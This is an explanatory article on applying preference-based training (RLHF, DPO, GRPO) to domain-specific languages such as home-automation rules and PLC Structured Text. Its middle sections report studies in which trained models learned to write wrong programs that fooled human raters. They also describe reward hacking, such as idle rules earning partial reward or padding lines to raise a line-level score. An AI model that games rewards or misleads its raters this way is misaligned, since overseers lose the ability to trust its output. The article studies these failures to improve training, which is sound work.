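# Aligning general-purpose language models to human preferences in domain-specific languages

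## Human feedback, formal languages and what there is to judge in a program

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. Developers then train it further so that its answers suit the people who use it. In much of this further training, people or automatic tools score the model's answers, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Researchers developed these methods mainly on prose, such as summaries, advice and conversation. But people also ask language models for database queries, controller programs for factories, circuit descriptions and spreadsheet formulas. These are programs in a domain-specific language (DSL), a formal language designed for one kind of task, with its own grammar and a fixed meaning for each valid program. Whether these methods also work on such programs depends on who or what can judge a program,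 and on how much of what the user wants the judgement covers.

### What sets these languages apart

In *When and How to Develop Domain-Specific Languages*, Mernik, Heering and Sloane (2005) list SQL for database queries, HTML for web pages, LaTeX for typesetting and VHDL for hardware design as widely used domain-specific languages (DSLs). An early example is APT, a language for numerically controlled machine tools that engineers developed in 1957 and 1958. General-purpose languages such as Python and Java are meant for programs of any kind, but Mernik and colleagues treat domain-specificity as a matter of degree. They place Cobol, which some people count as a DSL for business, much closer to C++ than to a small notation for writing grammars. Some DSLs only describe a structure, and nobody can test such a description by executing it.

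A judge can check more about a DSL program than about prose. The grammar of a DSL is usually small, and a parser (the tool that reads a text according to the grammar) determines whether a text belongs to the language. English has no such parser, and a sentence with a mistake in it is usually still understood. The definition of a DSL also fixes what a valid program means, whereas two careful readers can disagree about what a paragraph implies. A DSL's narrow scope makes its programs easier to check as well. Mernik and colleagues point out that a DSL permits kinds of analysis and verification that would be much harder, or unfeasible, in a general-purpose language.

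The difficulties are shortages of training text and expert judges. *A Survey on LLM-based Code Generation* (Joel, Wu and Fard, 2024), which covers rare languages and DSLs, reviews 111 papers and identifies recurring problems: little training data, specialised syntax that general code collections hardly contain, and no standard benchmark for many of the languages. It excludes SQL because so many researchers had already covered it, so a DSL need not be a rare language. One study in the survey relied on chemists to inspect generated laboratory procedures, since automatic scores could not measure whether a plan was scientifically sound. It is feasible to hire forty people to compare two paragraphs of advice, but much harder to find forty who can compare two synthesis plans.

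### Five answers to one request

Take an invented home-automation language in which each rule gives a time, some days and an action. The house has a list of devices, and `porch_light` is on it. A user asks a language model to turn on the porch light at sunset on weekdays, and the model produces five candidates:

```
A  rule { at: sunset;  days: mon-fri; do: porch_light.on
B  rule { at: sunset;  days: mon-fri; do: veranda_lamp.on }
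C  rule { at: sunrise; days: mon-fri; do: porch_light.on }
D  rule { at: sunset;  days: all;     do: porch_light.on }
E  rule { at: sunrise + daylength;
          days: not (sat or not (not sun)); do: porch_light.on }
```

Candidate A lacks its closing brace and does not parse. Candidate B parses but refers to a veranda lamp, which the house does not have. A machine can find both faults without knowing the request, by checking A against the grammar and B against the device list. One tool often does both checks. *Exploring RL-based LLM Training for Formal Language Tasks with Programmed Rewards* (Padula and Soemers, 2024) uses Ludii, a language for describing board games. Ludii's compiler, which turns a description into a game that runs, rejects both syntax errors and games that use an undefined piece.

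C and D would be correct programs for a user with a different request. Inspecting the program alone will not reveal the fault, which is a mismatch between the program and the request. A machine can help only after a person has also put the request into a checkable form, such as the expected log of a simulated week: lamp on at sunset from Monday to Friday, no action at the weekend. Comparing a run with that log tests functional correctness, which means whether the program does what the user asked when it runs, regardless of how it looks. The check is only as reliable as the log. If the log covers only a Wednesday, D passes, and the result is a false positive, a wrong program that the judge accepts as right. Because the language is small, a checker can try all seven days, but few Python programs can be tested so exhaustively.

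E passes the full-week test because sunrise plus the length of the day is sunset, and its tangled negations are equivalent to Monday to Friday. Whoever has to change the rule next winter will still dislike how it is written. A machine can count operators or characters, but only people can establish whether such a count matches what readers dislike. The request also left out part of what the user wanted, such as whether a public holiday on a Tuesday counts as a weekday and when the lamp should go off again. Anyone who writes the test log has to guess or ask.

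Training needs these judgements as a number, the reward, which it tries to increase. Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, surveyed more than fifty papers and sorted the rewards by source: deterministic tools such as compilers and test runs, comparison with a reference answer, and learned evaluators. A compiler or a test run gives a programmed reward, meaning one computed by a written procedure. Comparison with a reference takes little compute, but it can rank programs wrongly. In the porch light example, the plain correct answer differs from A by one missing brace and from D by one entry, but shares much less text with E. A score for textual overlap would therefore rank A, which does not parse, and D, which also runs at weekends, above E, which works. Masud and colleagues recommend basing the reward on execution wherever a program can run, and using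 similarity as a supplement at most.

### How human feedback becomes a reward

For prose there is no compiler and seldom a test, so developers turned to people. Reinforcement learning is training by trial: the model produces answers, each answer earns a reward, and the training shifts probability towards answers that earn more. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) the reward derives from people's judgements. An early version is in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), where labellers picked the best of four continuations of a text. The best-known version followed at OpenAI, where Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired 40 contractors and proceeded in three steps:

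1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained the model to imitate them. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and the data set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. Contractors ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. From these rankings the team trained a reward model, a second model that predicts which answer people would favour.
3. The model answered about 31,000 further prompts, and reinforcement learning raised the scores that the reward model gave to its answers.

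Contractors then preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

The usual reward model rests on the Bradley-Terry formula. For a request $x$ and a preference pair, meaning two answers of which a judge has marked $y_w$ as better than $y_l$, it sets

$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

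Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being preferred, and an answer that leads by one point has a 73% probability. Adding ten points to the score of every answer to a request changes nothing, because the probabilities depend only on the difference between scores. A score from such a model is therefore relative, unlike a compiler's pass or fail result.

The reinforcement learning step then looks for a model $\pi_\theta$ that maximises

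$$\mathbb{E}\big(r(x,y)\big) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model, usually the model after SFT. The Kullback-Leibler divergence (KL) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. In practice trainers subtract $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the reward of each answer. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become ten times as probable loses about 0.23 points. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the model in the region where the reward model is accurate and stops the answers from collapsing into a few high-scoring ones. The first reason matters much less when the reward comes from a compiler, which is as reliable on strange programs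 as on familiar ones. Padula and Soemers add that the penalty assumes a starting model already close to the desired one. That assumption is doubtful for a language the model can barely write.

The algorithm in the third step was proximal policy optimization (PPO). For every token (a word or word fragment) PPO compares the current probability with the probability just before the update and calls the ratio $\rho$. It also needs an advantage $A$, which states how much better the outcome was than the model could have expected at that point. PPO maximises the average of

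$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, raising the probability of a token in a good answer by more than 20% within one update does not increase the objective further. Clipping limits the change in each update, while the KL penalty limits the total distance from the starting model. PPO estimates the advantage with another network, the value model, which it trains to predict the reward.

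### Learning from pairs without a reward model

Rafailov and colleagues found a way around both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their starting point is that the objective above has an exact solution: the best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, so that the probabilities sum to one. Turned around, this equation expresses the reward through the model's own probabilities, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the request. In the Bradley-Terry formula that term cancels, because both answers belong to the same request. What remains is a loss that ordinary training can minimise, direct preference optimization (DPO):

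$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\big(h(y_w) - h(y_l)\big)$$

Here $h(y)$ stands for $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, where $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the current model and the starting model give to the answer $y$ for the request $x$.

When training starts, the two models are identical, so $h$ is zero for both answers and the loss for any pair is $\log 2$, or 0.693. If training then doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one, the loss falls to 0.626 with $\beta = 0.1$. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight in the update.

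The formula does not require a human judge, since a test run can mark E as better than C just as well as a labeller can. The preferred answer also does not have to be good. C and D are both wrong, but a sensible judge prefers D because it at least does its work on weekdays, and DPO will then favour D over C. This is useful if the model produces only bad candidates, but it also means that a large set of pairs can steer a model towards programs that no user asked for.

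### Scoring a group, and what happens when every attempt fails

The value model in PPO is typically about as large as the model in training, and it has to learn from a reward that usually arrives only at the last token. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning, removed it. Its algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model write a group of $G$ answers to the same request and measures each answer against the others:

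$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

All tokens of an answer share its advantage, and the rest works much as in PPO.

Let the model write four porch-light rules, and let the full-week test award 1 to a correct rule and 0 to any other. Three fail and one passes, so the rewards are 0, 0, 0, 1 and their mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.0625 three times and 0.5625 once. Their average is 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each failed rule gets an advantage of −0.25/0.433, or about −0.58, and the correct one gets 0.75/0.433, or about +1.73. Training makes the correct rule more probable and the other three less so. (The figures depend on a convention. He, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization*, divide by $G$ in the standard deviation, as above. *Save Your Saturated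 Data* (2026) has $G-1$, which would give −0.5 and +1.5.)

If all four rules fail, every reward is zero, and so are the mean and standard deviation. Implementations avoid dividing zero by zero with a small constant or a special case, and all four advantages come out as zero. *ExTra* (2026) gives a short proof that the reward part of the objective then has no gradient, whatever the model's parameters. If the trainer uses a KL penalty, only the penalty remains, and it pulls the model back to where it started. The model therefore learns nothing from four correct judgments. The same happens when all four rules are correct, though less is lost in that case.

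This happens often. He and colleagues trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems and found complete collapse in 28–45% of training batches. In *Train Less, Learn More* (2026), the share of problems on which every attempt failed correlated at −0.86 with the model's relative performance. Part of that correlation is probably trivial, since weak models fail more often anyway. He and colleagues also tried adding invented rewards to uniform groups so that the standard deviation is no longer zero, and accuracy rose by 4 to 6 percentage points. In a group of failures, however, all the real answers then receive the same negative advantage, so the model learns to avoid them without learning which came closest.

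The model needs a finer reward to learn that. A sparse reward is zero for nearly all failed attempts, while a dense reward also measures how close a failed attempt came to succeeding. Suppose a rule that compiles earns the fraction of the seven days on which the lamp behaves as the user asked, and anything else earns zero. Candidates A and B get 0, C gets 2/7 because it correctly does nothing at the weekend, and D gets 5/7. In a GRPO group, A, B, C and D then have advantages of −0.86, −0.86, +0.12 and +1.59, whereas all four advantages were zero with the sparse reward.

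The problem is that C gets a small push upwards for doing nothing at weekends, and a rule that never turns on any lamp would also earn 2/7. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this worse because it removes the scale of the rewards. If nothing else in the group compiles, the idle rule receives +1.73, the same as a perfect rule would have received in its place. A model that drifts towards idle rules for this reason is reward hacking, which means raising the reward in a way its designers did not want. In their survey, Masud and colleagues list sparse rewards, reward hacking and proxies that don't match what the program does among the recurring failures. They advise counting the softer scores only after the program has passed the hard check. This removes the reward for the idle rule, but it again leaves a model that never passes without a training signal.

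### Two things that "transfer" can mean

The claim that feedback methods transfer from prose to formal languages can mean two things. The first is that GRPO or DPO also works when the answers are programs and a new judge, built for that language, supplies the rewards or pairs. The second is that preferences learned from judgements on one kind of output carry over to another kind without new judgements, so that a model also improves on the other kind or a reward model scores it correctly.

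The method is certainly used beyond prose. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook still under revision in November 2026, lists reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards as a standard part of training language models, alongside SFT and preference training. That technique's main successes are in mathematics and coding, fields with plenty of training text. Padula and Soemers, who used programmed rewards on much smaller models, concluded that direct reinforcement learning may suit modest changes such as alignment better than learning new tasks. It is unclear from their result how well larger models would do.

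Ouyang and colleagues offer an early hint about whether preferences carry over to code. Their training prompts were mostly English and contained very little about code, yet the finished model could follow instructions to summarise code and answer questions about it, and it sometimes followed instructions in languages other than English. This informal observation suggests that a general tendency to follow instructions carries over, but a summary of a program is still prose. Whether a preference for readable English carries over to readable rules for a porch light needs to be measured separately.

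Both kinds of transfer also depend on what the model can already do. A model that answers with C or D knows the home-automation language but writes the wrong thing in it, while one that keeps producing A does not know the language. B is ambiguous, since the model may never have seen the device list. If one attempt in a hundred is correct, a group of four contains a correct one about 4% of the time and a group of 64, the size in *DeepSeekMath*, about 47% of the time, so enough time and computing power will get the training started. If the model never writes a valid program, no group size helps. Padula and Soemers describe this as a flat reward landscape, which an untrained model faces in Ludii. Such a model first needs the manual in its prompt or worked examples to imitate through fine-tuning, which was the most common technique in the papers that Joel and colleagues reviewed. Before any training,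 one can tell the two cases apart with little computation by sampling a few dozen answers and counting separately how many compile and how many pass.

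## People judging programs: two experiments with human raters

RLHF began with human judges, so the obvious way to extend it to programs is to have people judge them. Whether that works depends on how often people notice that a program is wrong, and whether they still notice after the model has been trained to satisfy them. Two experiments with human raters offer evidence on this, but both used Python, so their results apply to DSLs only to the extent that short Python functions resemble short DSL programs.

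### A reward that imitates what raters check

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes answers better or only makes them look better. Their models had seven billion parameters, which was small even then, and far stronger models have since replaced them, but the part of the experiment with human raters is less dated. The team chose two tasks with known correct answers so that they could check the raters as well as the model.

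The prose task came from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension data set with passages of about 5,000 tokens. The model received a question with two possible answers, picked one and wrote an argument for it. The programming task came from APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. The model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test.

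After supervised fine-tuning, Wen and colleagues trained both models with PPO. For the reading task they tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare the answers of two models. For programs they had too few human judgements to train a reward model, so they wrote a procedure that imitates a rater. In a pilot study their raters had mostly judged programs by trying simple tests, 2.4 per program on average, so they set the reward to 1 if a program passed the two simplest of its APPS tests and 0 otherwise. They counted a test as simple if many programs from the initial model passed it.

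People then judged answers to 250 items per task, from the model before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version wrote each answer. The reading questions had 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, who were given three minutes per item. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs. They had ten minutes for each program and could run it on test inputs they wrote themselves. The team had picked these ten from twenty after a trial round, and paid them $9 for each correct judgement made with full confidence. Conditions are usually worse on websites that collect votes from anonymous users, who may spend a minute on each vote.

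### More approval, more mistakes

Correctness hardly changed in any version of the experiment, but the raters' judgements did:

| | Reading, reward model for this task | Reading, general reward model | Programs, two simplest tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Rater error, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positives, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

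Approval is the share of answers that raters accepted, and rater error is the share of their judgements that were wrong. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters accepted, counting only items that the model got wrong both before and after training.

Before reinforcement learning, people judged programs better than arguments about a text. The ability to run the code probably explains part of this. But the programming raters also had more than three times as long, and hardly anyone can read a passage of nearly 4,000 words in three minutes. The reading raters' error rate was never far from the 50% expected from guessing, and with the task-specific reward model it ended up higher than that.

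The advantage on programs did not last. After training, raters misjudged 45.7% of the programs, a higher rate than the reading raters had started with. They spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so reduced effort does not explain the decline. Nine of the ten raters became less accurate. With so few raters, the result only just reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.049), so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

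The raters' notes and test inputs show why they accepted wrong programs. A wrong program from the initial model usually failed the first test a rater tried. A wrong program from the trained model could pass all three to five of a rater's tests, even when it did worse on the official ones. In one pair, the trained model's program passed 26.8% of the official tests and the initial model's passed 58.3%, yet the rater recognized only the initial model's as wrong. The trained model's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions, more tangled branching, and fewer of the crude mistakes raters look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. Raters who could not follow the logic fell back on simple tests, and the training had rewarded the model for passing tests of that kind.

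In the porch-light example, a reward based on the Wednesday-only log would have the same effect, because a rater who also tries only a Wednesday would miss what the reward missed.

### Raters share their mistakes

Wen and colleagues also measured how closely raters' verdicts on programs correlated with each other and with test results. The verdicts of two raters correlated at 0.63. The two-test reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, and the full set of tests correlated with them at only 0.49. The two-test reward therefore predicted a rater's verdict almost as well as another rater did.

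These figures also show that the raters' mistakes were not independent. If they had been, the correlation between two raters would come only from each one's correlation with the truth, and would be about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). The measured value is far higher, so the raters must have tended to misjudge the same programs, presumably because they tried the same few easy inputs. Adding more raters would reduce random error but do little to correct these shared mistakes.

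A better reward helped more. In another run, Wen and colleagues rewarded a program only if it passed all of its APPS tests, and had people judge a random 160 of the 250 items. This time correctness rose, false positives rose much less than with the two-test reward, and the raters' confidence in their verdicts became better calibrated. This suggests that most of the harm came from using only the two simplest tests instead of the full set, not from reinforcement learning itself.

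### Problems with the reading task

The comparison between prose and programs is weaker than the table suggests. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on the ICLR Blogposts site. They found that the code cut the stories in the reading task so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the story at all. A model trained under those conditions can learn to sound convincing but has little chance of learning to answer correctly. Wen told them that the reward model lacked the story because human judges in earlier work had lacked it too. Chandna and colleagues object that those judges had other aids, and that the original paper never mentions the restriction.

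They then repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story, switching from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, and letting the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and rising reward no longer came with falling correctness. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full story accounts for most of the gain. But the original pattern of rising reward and falling correctness did not return, so it must also have depended on the older model or how they prompted it. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the model with the task-specific reward.

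The programming task had milder problems. The code truncated about 30–35% of the problem descriptions at 384 tokens and limited each program to the same length. Chandna and colleagues suspect that the limit on programs encouraged dense code, which is harder for people to read. That may well account for some of the loss of readability, but it does not easily explain why false positives rose so much less when the reward included all the tests, if Wen and colleagues kept the same limits for that run. The finding about programs is therefore still reasonably good evidence, but we can learn little from the reading figures about RLHF on prose under normal conditions.

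### Marking each line and weighting the raters

*Aligning Crowd-sourced Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning on Code Generation* (Wong and Tan, 2025) presents cRLHF, a method in which several people mark every line of a program as right or wrong. These marks show where the faults are, which a verdict on the whole program would not. A formula combines the marks, giving more weight to reliable raters, and the share of lines it labels correct becomes the reward, so the method needs no separate reward model.

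The formula is an application of Bayes' rule. Each line starts with a 50% chance of being correct. Rater $i$ has a reliability $p_i$, the probability that a mark from this person is right. Let $\epsilon_i$ be +1 if the rater accepts the line and −1 if the rater rejects it. Then

$$P(\text{line correct}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \epsilon_i \log\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}\Big)$$

with the same function $\sigma$ as in the Bradley-Terry formula. It is easier to calculate with odds, which simply multiply. Wong and Tan illustrate their method with three raters of reliability 0.6, 0.8 and 0.3. Suppose the first two accept a line and the third rejects it. The first rater contributes odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 and the second 0.8/0.2 = 4. The third is wrong seven times out of ten, so a rejection from this person counts in the line's favour, with odds of 0.7/0.3 = 2.33. The product is 14 to 1, a probability of 14/15, or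 about 0.93. If the third rater had accepted the line as well, the probability would have been only 0.72.

The method therefore gets information even from someone who is usually wrong, provided that it has measured that person's reliability correctly. It begins with 19 questions whose answers are already known, and raises or lowers its estimate of each rater's reliability after every mark. The published update rule is incomplete. It changes a rater's log-odds by an amount that depends on how certain the system is of the answer, and it sets this certainty to 1 for the known questions. The log-odds of 1 are infinite, so after a single mark the system would treat a rater as either always right or always wrong. A working program has to cap the step, and in the paper's illustration the reliabilities move by 0.1.

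A more serious problem with multiplying the odds is that it is valid only if the raters make their mistakes independently. If three raters of reliability 0.7 all accept a line, the formula gives it a probability of 0.93. But if all three relied on the same easy test, their agreement adds no information beyond one rater's judgment, and the probability should be 0.7. The correlations that Wen and colleagues measured suggest that people who judge programs share many of their mistakes, in which case the formula will overstate the raters' combined reliability.

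### What the line score rewards

A line counts as correct if its probability exceeds 0.5, and the reward for a program is

$$s = \frac{\text{correct lines}}{\text{all lines}}$$

This dense reward can distinguish between two failed attempts, but it measures how much of the text is right, not whether the program works. A ten-line program with one wrong line scores 0.9, even if that line makes every result wrong. The model can raise the score to 0.95 by padding the program with ten harmless lines.

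Wong and Tan's own example shows the same weakness. Their six-line function should find the highest common factor of two numbers, but two of its lines are wrong. It returns 0 for every pair of positive whole numbers, yet with perfect raters it would score 4/6, or 0.67. The marks identify the faulty lines, which would be useful to a model that keeps failing. But cRLHF reduces the marks to one number for the whole program before training, so the model never receives that information.

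### A gain of 0.2 points

Wong and Tan recruited ten students, from beginners to experts, to score programs as coursework. For each model, the students scored four programs for each of 15 problems from LeetCode, a website for practising programming. Wong and Tan used the scores to train 17 open models, the largest with 15 billion parameters, and tested them on two collections of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Their main measure was pass@1, the probability that a single attempt passes all the tests.

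On average, pass@1 rose by about 0.2 percentage points on both collections, which is a third of one problem on HumanEval's 164. Eight of the 17 models improved on HumanEval and nine on MBPP. More than half of the gain on each collection came from one model, InCoder-6B, which rose from 7.0% to 8.6% on HumanEval and from 7.0% to 8.7% on MBPP. Without it, the average gain is below 0.1 points. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts passes rose more, by 1.2 points on HumanEval and 0.6 on MBPP.

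Wong and Tan call the improvements significant but name the small amount of feedback as a major limitation. They compared each model only with itself before training, so the experiment cannot show whether the students' marks produced the gain or whether any brief extra training would have done the same. Each model also had only sixty marked programs, while Ouyang and colleagues used 33,000 ranked prompts for their reward model. The experiment is not good evidence that line marks improve a model, but it is too small to rule that out.

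Wong and Tan propose extending cRLHF to DSLs such as CVX, in which a user states an optimization problem as variables, an objective and constraints, and leaves the calculation to a solver. They report no test of this. CVX might suit the method better than Python in one respect, because each line states a separate condition that a rater can compare with the request. But an important fault in a CVX program is a missing constraint. If an investment plan should forbid negative holdings but doesn't, every line in it may still be correct, in which case it would score 1.0. Raters would also have to understand convex optimization, which makes them harder to find than students who can read Python.

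### How well people judge code in newer studies

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) supports Wen and colleagues' finding that people accept too many wrong programs. The experiment gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with an assertion written by a language model. An assertion is a formal statement of what must be true once a function has run. The programmers had to decide by reading whether each assertion was correct. They recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones, and they were equally confident in both cases, at about 4 out of 5.

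Assertions are the closest thing to a DSL program in any of these studies because they are short and declarative and have an exact meaning. Even so, they were not easy to judge. For a function that returns the elements two lists have in common, without repeats, the incorrect assertion failed whenever the first list contained a shared element twice. Only 10% of the participants who saw it noticed the fault, though running the assertion on such a list would have exposed it.

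Comments explaining the assertions did not improve people's judgments overall. When a comment left out part of what the assertion required, people judged less accurately than with an exact comment and more confidently than with no comment. Kaufman and colleagues found no sign that experienced programmers did better than others. In a separate session, ten developers thought aloud while judging assertions. Those who called an assertion wrong had usually worked through a concrete input on which it failed. When developers relied on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases.

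People should judge programs better when they can run them, and *BigCodeArena* (Zhuo, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public platform built on that idea. Users see two programs run side by side, can click through the results or edit the code, and then vote. The platform collected more than 14,000 conversations in five months. Zhuo and colleagues analyzed 4,731 votes, excluding conversations with fewer than two turns and those in which no code ran. This left no comparison group of voters who only read the code, so the votes do not show how much people gain from running it. Most of the language models that the team tried as judges matched the votes more often when they could see the output. Many of the tasks were web pages, games and diagrams, some of them in Mermaid, a DSL for drawing diagrams, and most faults in such programs are easy to see on the screen. Faults in the APPS programs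 are harder to see because a wrong number looks much like a right one.

It is less clear whether people agree more about code or about prose. The most direct evidence comes from *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a data set of about 40,000 comparisons between answers. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, its raters scored 0.897 for code and 0.896 for general requests. But Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest ratings for each item, and discarded items on which even those three differed strongly. This filter partly explains the high agreement in both groups, and agreement does not show that the raters were right. The figures are lower in *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), which did not remove disagreements. Three experts sorted 60 comments on code into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and each pair of experts agreed on between 48% and 75% of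 the comments.

Outside experiments, people check code much as Wen and colleagues' raters did. *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) surveyed 116 users of AI coding tools, and 73.3% said they run the code and look at the output. Only 26.7% use unit tests, and 25.0% read every line before running it. Nearly all (99.1%) had at least once accepted code that later turned out to contain a subtle bug. Those who read more carefully reported fewer such cases, though all of these figures are self-reported. Feedback that a company collects from ordinary use will mostly come from people who looked at the output of one or two runs, so it will be close to the two-test reward.

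People can judge programs carefully, but it takes a long time. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution*, Liu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had three developers compare each pair of programs, which took 23.4 minutes of working time per pair. The developers left between 15.1% and 40.3% of the tasks unsolved, depending on the criterion. They did best on correctness, which they could test by hand, and less well on speed and security, but none reported low confidence on any of the three. At that rate, one comparison for each of the 33,000 prompts in Ouyang and colleagues' data would take almost 13,000 hours. For a DSL with few expert users, collecting that many comparisons may be impossible.

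People are still needed to judge matters of taste, and it helps to separate those judgments from judgments of correctness. In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), 73 experts compared Python solutions to the same problem that differed along a named dimension, such as the number of comments. Three experts judged each pair, and the interface showed them what the difference was. This setup is easy to copy for a DSL with a reliable checker. The checker would discard every program that fails, so raters would only see pairs in which both programs work, such as the tangled porch-light rule E and a plainly written one. Raters' poor record at spotting faults would then matter much less, because they would only have to say which rule they would rather maintain.

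## Factory controller code: a compiler and a model as judges

Expert comparisons are slow to collect even for Python, and for factory code they are harder to get. A programmable logic controller (PLC) is an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives motors, valves and conveyors. It works in scans: it reads all its inputs, runs its program once, writes all its outputs and starts again. As Chang and Khan (2026), in *Trace2ST*, explain, timers, counters and other internal state carry over from one scan to the next. Engineers write many of these programs in Structured Text, a language with Pascal-like syntax from the international standard IEC 61131-3. A rule for filling a tank could look like this:

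```
IF level > 80.0 THEN
    pump := FALSE;
ELSIF level < 20.0 THEN
    pump := TRUE;
END_IF;
```

Between 20 and 80 the program assigns nothing, so the pump stays as it was in the previous scan. If a model writes a plain `ELSE` in place of the `ELSIF` line, the program still compiles, but the pump restarts as soon as the level falls back to 80, and then switches on and off rapidly around that level. A reviewer who tests only one very high level and one very low one will accept both versions.

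Little Structured Text is public. According to SmartFactoryOWL's *GeneriST*, a page about a programming assistant for Mitsubishi Electric controllers, companies consider their control logic a trade secret and do not want to send it to cloud services. The manuals run to thousands of pages and are partly images. Vendors also extend the standard differently. *AutoPLC Generating Vendor Aware Structured Text for Programmable Logic Controllers* (2025) gives the dialects of Siemens and CODESYS as examples and notes that engineers have to relearn details on each platform. A rater therefore needs to know the dialect and usually something about the machine.

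### The Siemens pipeline

Haag, Fuchs and colleagues (2024) at Siemens considered expert labels too expensive. In *Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback*, they instead used a compiler and a model judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. They started from Phi-3, an open model with 14 billion parameters. For supervised fine-tuning, they used GPT-4 to translate Python solutions from APPS, the set of programming puzzles Wen and colleagues also used, into about 2,000 Structured Text programs. They dropped puzzles that were too complex or too specific to Python, and added examples from OSCAT, a public library of controller functions. Most of the training programs were translated puzzles, which presumably contain few timers and little state that has to survive from scan to scan.

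After fine-tuning, the team repeated the following round nine times:

1. They drew requests at random from a set of 1,000, of which 900 came from APPS and 100 from OSCAT. The current model wrote 15 programs for each.
2. RuSTy, an open-source compiler for Structured Text, accepted or rejected each program.
3. GPT-3.5 marked each program that compiled as right or wrong. If none of the 15 compiled, it marked all of them.
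4. The team paired every program marked right with every program marked wrong for the same request. If at least one of the 15 compiled, those that did not compile counted as wrong.
5. They trained the model on these pairs with DPO, and the updated model wrote the programs for the next round.

Using new pairs in every round matters because a fixed set describes the mistakes the model made at the start, and the model may later make different ones.

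Suppose six of the 15 programs compile and the judge accepts two. Each accepted program is preferred to the 13 others, which gives 26 pairs. In 18 of these the losing program does not compile, and in the other eight it compiles but does the wrong thing. A weak model therefore learns mostly grammar from these pairs. As the model improves, more of the losing programs compile, and the judge's assessment of what they do has more influence on the training. The RuSTy compiler would not have been enough by itself, because an empty program also compiles, and a model that learned only from the compiler could drift towards writing very little.

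If no program compiles, the judge picks the winner from programs that all fail. At a compilation rate of 7%, all 15 attempts would fail for about a third of the requests (0.93¹⁵ ≈ 0.34) if every attempt had the same chance of compiling. DPO can still train on these pairs, which keeps difficult requests in the training data, but the preferred program in each pair is one that no controller can run.

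The first version of the paper has a different ranking rule. There Haag and colleagues give each program $i$ a mark $\kappa_i$ for compiling and a mark $\phi_i$ for meaning, each 0 or 1, and rank program $j$ above program $i$ if

$$\phi_i \le \kappa_i < \phi_j \le \kappa_j$$

The strict inequality in the middle holds only if $\kappa_i = 0$ and $\phi_j = 1$. So the formula ranks a fully correct program above one that does not compile, but leaves a program that compiles and does the wrong thing tied with all the others. The judge breaks the ties, leaving one winner and 14 losers. A second correct program would count as a loser, so DPO would train the model to prefer one correct answer over another. The later rule avoids this by pairing all accepted programs with all rejected ones.

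### Seventy percent compile, and about half of those pass the judge

The share of programs that compile rose from 5% to about 70%, compared with 40% for GPT-3.5. (The 5% is from the first version of the paper; the figure in the latest version is 7%.) The model judge accepted the meaning of about 45% of the programs, and about 39% both compiled and satisfied the judge. The results levelled off in the later rounds.

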